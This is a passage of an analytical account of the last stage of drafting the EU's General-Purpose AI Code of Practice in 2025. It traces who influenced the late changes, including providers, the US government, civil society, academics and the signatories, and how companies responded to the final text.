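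METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models, published a template for a safety framework a month after the final text of the Code. The template contains sample wording and blank sections for companies to complete, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. An earlier METR template included RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level. The August version draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing company policies, so a provider that uses it to set its tiers will partly be following what other companies already do.

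## From the third draft to the final text

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. The chairs published the final text 102 days later without opening another draft for comment, so most participants had no formal way to respond to the changes made in between. Several groups could still talk to the AI Office or the chairs, and some companies apparently saw the new wording before publication.

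### Who still had access

Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they got one only after the third draft, sometime before the end of April. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 recalls hearing there that "there would only be minor changes possible". MediaLaws' legal commentary *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* states that the AI Office never invited civil society to such a workshop, but van der Geest's first-hand account is more credible.

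What the organisations heard turned out to be wrong. The chairs later cut the safety chapter from 16 commitments to 10, dropped the minimum level of security for model weights, and stopped requiring providers to define an unacceptable tier of risk. The speakers at the workshop may have believed what they said, since the Commission was still aiming for May. But an organisation that believed them would have asked only for small corrections, and it had no further chance to comment when the chairs made larger changes.

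Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, while others stayed. One representative who stayed told the investigators that taking part let the drafters "rubber stamp" the result, but feared that the minimum requirements would fall further if they left.

STM's *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, an update from an association of scientific publishers, reports that the texts were with the AI Office, which had approached providers bilaterally "to secure support". Rightsholders had not seen the new copyright measures and were asking for more transparency. The bilateral talks were still going on in mid-June, according to LexisNexis' *EU to finalise GPAI Code of Practice July 2025* (2025). If the AI Office was negotiating while the chairs were drafting, some of the late changes may have come from those talks rather than the chairs' own reading of the comments.

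STM also expected the AI Office to consult the AI Board in June. The chairs had briefed the European Parliament's working group during the earlier rounds, but in July a group of Parliament's negotiators, including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss, complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they alleged the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency measures and a weakening of the rules on risk assessment and mitigation. They added that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft.

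Benifei and McNamara nevertheless welcomed the Code and urged every provider to sign all of it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The duties were to apply within weeks, and both preferred an imperfect code with signatures to no code.

Nearly a thousand people attended the last plenary on 3 July, but the AI Office had not yet published the text it was presenting (Szczepanski, 2025, *AI Act*), and most participants could not read it for another week. The AI Office was already promoting the text by then. An internal document seen by Kroet (2025, *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*) describes a workshop planned for the same week, with the "benefits of signing the Code" on the agenda.

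### The US government's letter

In April, the US government's Mission to the EU sent the European Commission comments on the third draft. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, calls this an official démarche, a formal diplomatic approach. The Mission asked the Commission to pause implementing the AI Act or at least to correct the Code. It wanted a more flexible, less prescriptive text that kept closer to the Act, protected trade secrets better and made clear how it related to EU copyright law.

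The Mission also sent the letter to several European governments, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). These governments had representatives on the AI Board, which would later have to assess the Code, so the letter could have had an effect even if the chairs ignored it.

The Commission at first refused the request for a pause, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported around the start of May. But by 10 June a pause was formally under discussion, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*, though the Commission continued to work on the Code. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned.

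The final text did move towards the Mission's other requests, as it is shorter and leaves more of the security goals and risk tiers to the provider. But American companies had already asked for most of these changes, and Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, notes that the Mission echoed their concerns. It is therefore unclear from the changes alone whether the letter, the companies or the chairs' own judgement led to them. An AI Office official told Kroet in May that the companies' attitude to the Code had not changed with the new administration. None of the press accounts mentions the Mission citing a study or a test result.

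### What experts and companies asked for after the deadline

Legal scholar Martin Ebers published his criticism on 8 April, nine days after comments closed. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), he argues that the Commission would have to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a type of decision that may put a law into practice but may not add to it. Any duty missing from the AI Act would therefore be unlawful. He gives three main examples:

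- outside evaluation of the most capable models before release
- checks on whether other people's web crawlers had respected websites' instructions when they collected training data
- steps to keep products built on a model from repeatedly producing content that infringes copyright

Ebers asked the Commission and the AI Board not to approve the draft without amendments. The chairs dropped one of the three duties he objected to, the checks on other people's crawlers, and kept the other two. Companies had opposed the same copyright measure, so it is hard to credit Ebers with the change. His main argument also became much weaker because the Commission never adopted an implementing act. It relied instead on an assessment that the Code was adequate, and companies remained free to comply in another way.

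Microsoft's paper on the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, appears to date from the same day. Besides its case against mandatory outside assessment, it contains a series of precise amendments, which can be checked against the final text:

| Microsoft's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional | Required by default |
| Move harmful manipulation off the required list | Still required |
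| Remove qualifications for internal evaluation teams | Kept |
| Merge overlapping commitments | 16 commitments became 10 |
| Remove an early "adequacy assessment" of each model | No separate step for each model |
| Test only in languages the provider claims to support | Evaluation rules do not mention languages |

The third draft required the adequacy assessment four weeks after a provider notified the Commission of a new model. Microsoft objected that training would often still be under way, so the provider would have to describe the risks of a model it had not finished or tested. It suggested moving the useful parts into the safety framework and the later report on the model. The final text broadly follows that suggestion. The provider must have confirmed its framework, which covers its models in general, within four weeks of notification.

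The argument about timing was good, and the chairs could accept it without giving up a test. The final text matches the paper's requests on length, procedure and scope, but not those that would have removed a risk that providers must assess, an outside check or a standard for testers. Other participants may have raised the same points, so the table shows where the paper and the final text agree, but not whether the paper influenced the text.

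*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was the late research closest to these disputes. It compared the safety and security measures in the third draft with the commitments and practices that leading AI companies had adopted voluntarily. The University of Oxford's page for the report is dated 11 July, the day after the final text came out. An earlier version may well have circulated, since the team worked from the March draft.

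This kind of evidence could have helped the chairs judge complaints that a measure went far beyond existing practice. If one large developer already did what another called unworkable, the chairs had a reason to keep the measure. But the comparison required a detailed draft, and the chairs published the third draft only 19 days before the last deadline. A team could have started with the second draft in December, though it would have had to redo much of the work in March.

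### The open letter of 25 June

More than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June, 15 days before publication. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", as quoted in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn Against* by CAIDP, one of the signatory organisations.

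According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they requested mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk, a way to review the Code regularly and amend it in an emergency, and more staff for the AI Office. They wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 in the wider team implementing the Act.

The final text requires outside testing by default, as the third draft did, so the signatories were defending an existing measure against late removal. On reviews, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission for much the same thing as the letter in their closing statement, issued the same day as the final text. They proposed updates about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. They wrote that they had recommended such a mechanism before, so the idea did not come from the letter.

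The chairs took up the request for staff more clearly than any other late contribution. In the same statement, they endorse "the view recently put forward by a group of AI experts" and repeat both figures and the name of the unit. They do not name the letter, but they almost certainly meant it. By the standards applied elsewhere in the drafting, this is strong evidence that the chairs read a document and agreed with it. However, the request concerns the Commission's budget, not any commitment in the Code.

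The chairs praised the AI Office's staff but wrote that constant urgent deadlines made it "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what these meant for the office. During the drafting, the chairs had largely done this work themselves, without pay. They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical experience.

### The argument over signatures

On 30 June, ten days before publication, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati criticised the last stage of the drafting in Tech Policy Press. Nemitz had retired that year from the Commission, where he had been a director and principal adviser, and Oueslati had co-written the case for outside assessment in March. They complained about exclusive access and, more broadly, argued that the Commission had let the signatures of large American companies become the measure of the Code's success, so that a company could dilute the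 text by threatening not to sign.

They thought the Commission was underestimating its own power. It could give the Code general validity even if no company signed it, which would make the Code the official way of judging compliance. They also pointed out that companies often call a rule unworkable and then follow it. Google, for instance, said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its search results, but now processes hundreds of thousands a year.

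The comparison with Google supports their point about company rhetoric, but a search engine can follow a clear takedown rule, whereas compliance with a rule on outside testing depends on whether enough qualified testers exist, however determined the company is. Their legal alternative was available in June 2025, though the Commission would have needed approval from member states, some of which had received the American letter. The Commission never used this power, and lawmakers removed it in 2026.

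Neither the Commission nor the chairs seem to have answered the article directly. The closest thing to an answer came before the article, in April, when Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar charge. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet then that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels, but his reply could not cover what happened in June. In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote only that they had incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts and had made "difficult trade-offs".

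### Three ways of being late

Everything submitted after 30 March missed the written deadline, but this mattered much less to some contributors than to others. Microsoft, as a provider, could raise its amendments in talks with the AI Office, and the US Mission could write to the Commission and expect a reaction. Ebers, like a research team with a new result, could only publish and hope that a chair or an official read his argument.

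A contribution could also come after the structure was fixed. By 11 March, the chairs had settled the main parts of the safety chapter, including the four required risks, outside evaluation by default, and a framework and report from each provider. The AI Office was already planning around this structure in May. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes an upcoming €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help with assessing risks. Four lots matched the four required risks, one covered "sociotechnical risks", and one covered software to test AI agents. The work would include risk modelling and new evaluation tools that the chairs could have used in 2024, but it would instead help the AI Office apply a Code that was already finished.

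The fixed structure favoured anyone who wanted less text. The chairs could still delete a number, merge two commitments or turn a requirement into an example in a few hours. To add a new duty, they would have had to define it, fit it to the rest of the chapter and defend it to companies that had never seen it. The chairs did add passages on fundamental rights after the March letters, but these mostly extended existing lists.

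The last way a research input could be late was to arrive after the companies had made their conditions for signing clear. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign. In May, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked the Commission to keep the Code "as simple as possible", and the bilateral talks continued into June. Nobody has published the conditions, so it is uncertain when the AI Office knew them all, but it was probably before the last week of June, when some companies reportedly had the latest text.

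The Nobel laureates wrote their letter that same week. A new obligation would then have reopened an agreement with each company just before the duties took effect. For this reason, the chairs might have accepted the findings of even a strong new study, for example on how often outside testers find dangers that a company has missed, and still left the text unchanged. The letter's staffing figures imposed no obligations on the companies, and the chairs could endorse them in a statement that needed nobody's signature.

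### Red lines, approval and signatures

Alexander Peukert inferred from the quick signatures and approval that the final text already reflected the red lines of all the key actors, which fits this account. Because he means mainly the chairs, the providers and the Commission, his view is also consistent with Parliament's complaint about the late changes and with civil society's frustration.

His inference also helps to separate what companies disliked from what they would not accept. Microsoft had argued against mandatory outside assessment and against including harmful manipulation as a required risk. Both stayed in the Code and Microsoft still signed, so neither can have been unacceptable to it. The chairs may therefore have had more room to keep demanding measures than the lobbying papers suggested. But nobody outside the talks can tell which measures they removed because a company would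 otherwise have refused to sign.

Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA said that the final Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, according to Andrews, though he acknowledged that the safety and security measures were more streamlined. Benifei said that providers had obtained "important concessions" through the changes and had no excuse for not upholding the Code.

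The Commission offered signatories an informal one-year grace period as another incentive, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). During that year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented their commitments as acting in good faith. The concession was smaller than it seems, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

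On 17 July the AI Office invited providers to sign the Code. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments that the Code was adequate. According to MediaLaws, the Commission's opinion compared the Code with the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and found that its three chapters covered them. The Act calls for key performance indicators "as appropriate", and the Code has none. The Commission accepted this for now because implementation was at an early stage and the companies differed in capacity, but it encouraged them to consider developing indicators later. MediaLaws objects that the opinion largely avoids the complaints about unequal access.

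Twenty-six companies signed the code at the outset. The list on the European Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, later grew to 28, not counting xAI. Many of the signatories are small firms to which the safety chapter is unlikely to apply. The chairs had written that chapter for 5 to 15 providers, so the signatures of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few others mattered far more for it than the total number.

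Meta refused to sign the final Code, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, criticised it. The company had announced its decision five months before the final text existed, so the refusal is poor evidence about the effect of the last changes. No late concession seems to have been enough to win Meta over.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In May an AI Office official had told Kroet that signing parts of the Code was not yet on the table. The Act lets providers of less capable models leave out the safety chapter, but it does not mention the reverse, a company that accepts the safety rules and declines those on transparency and copyright. The Commission accepted the partial signature all the same, which was easier to do because the chairs had by then split the Code into three separately authored chapters.
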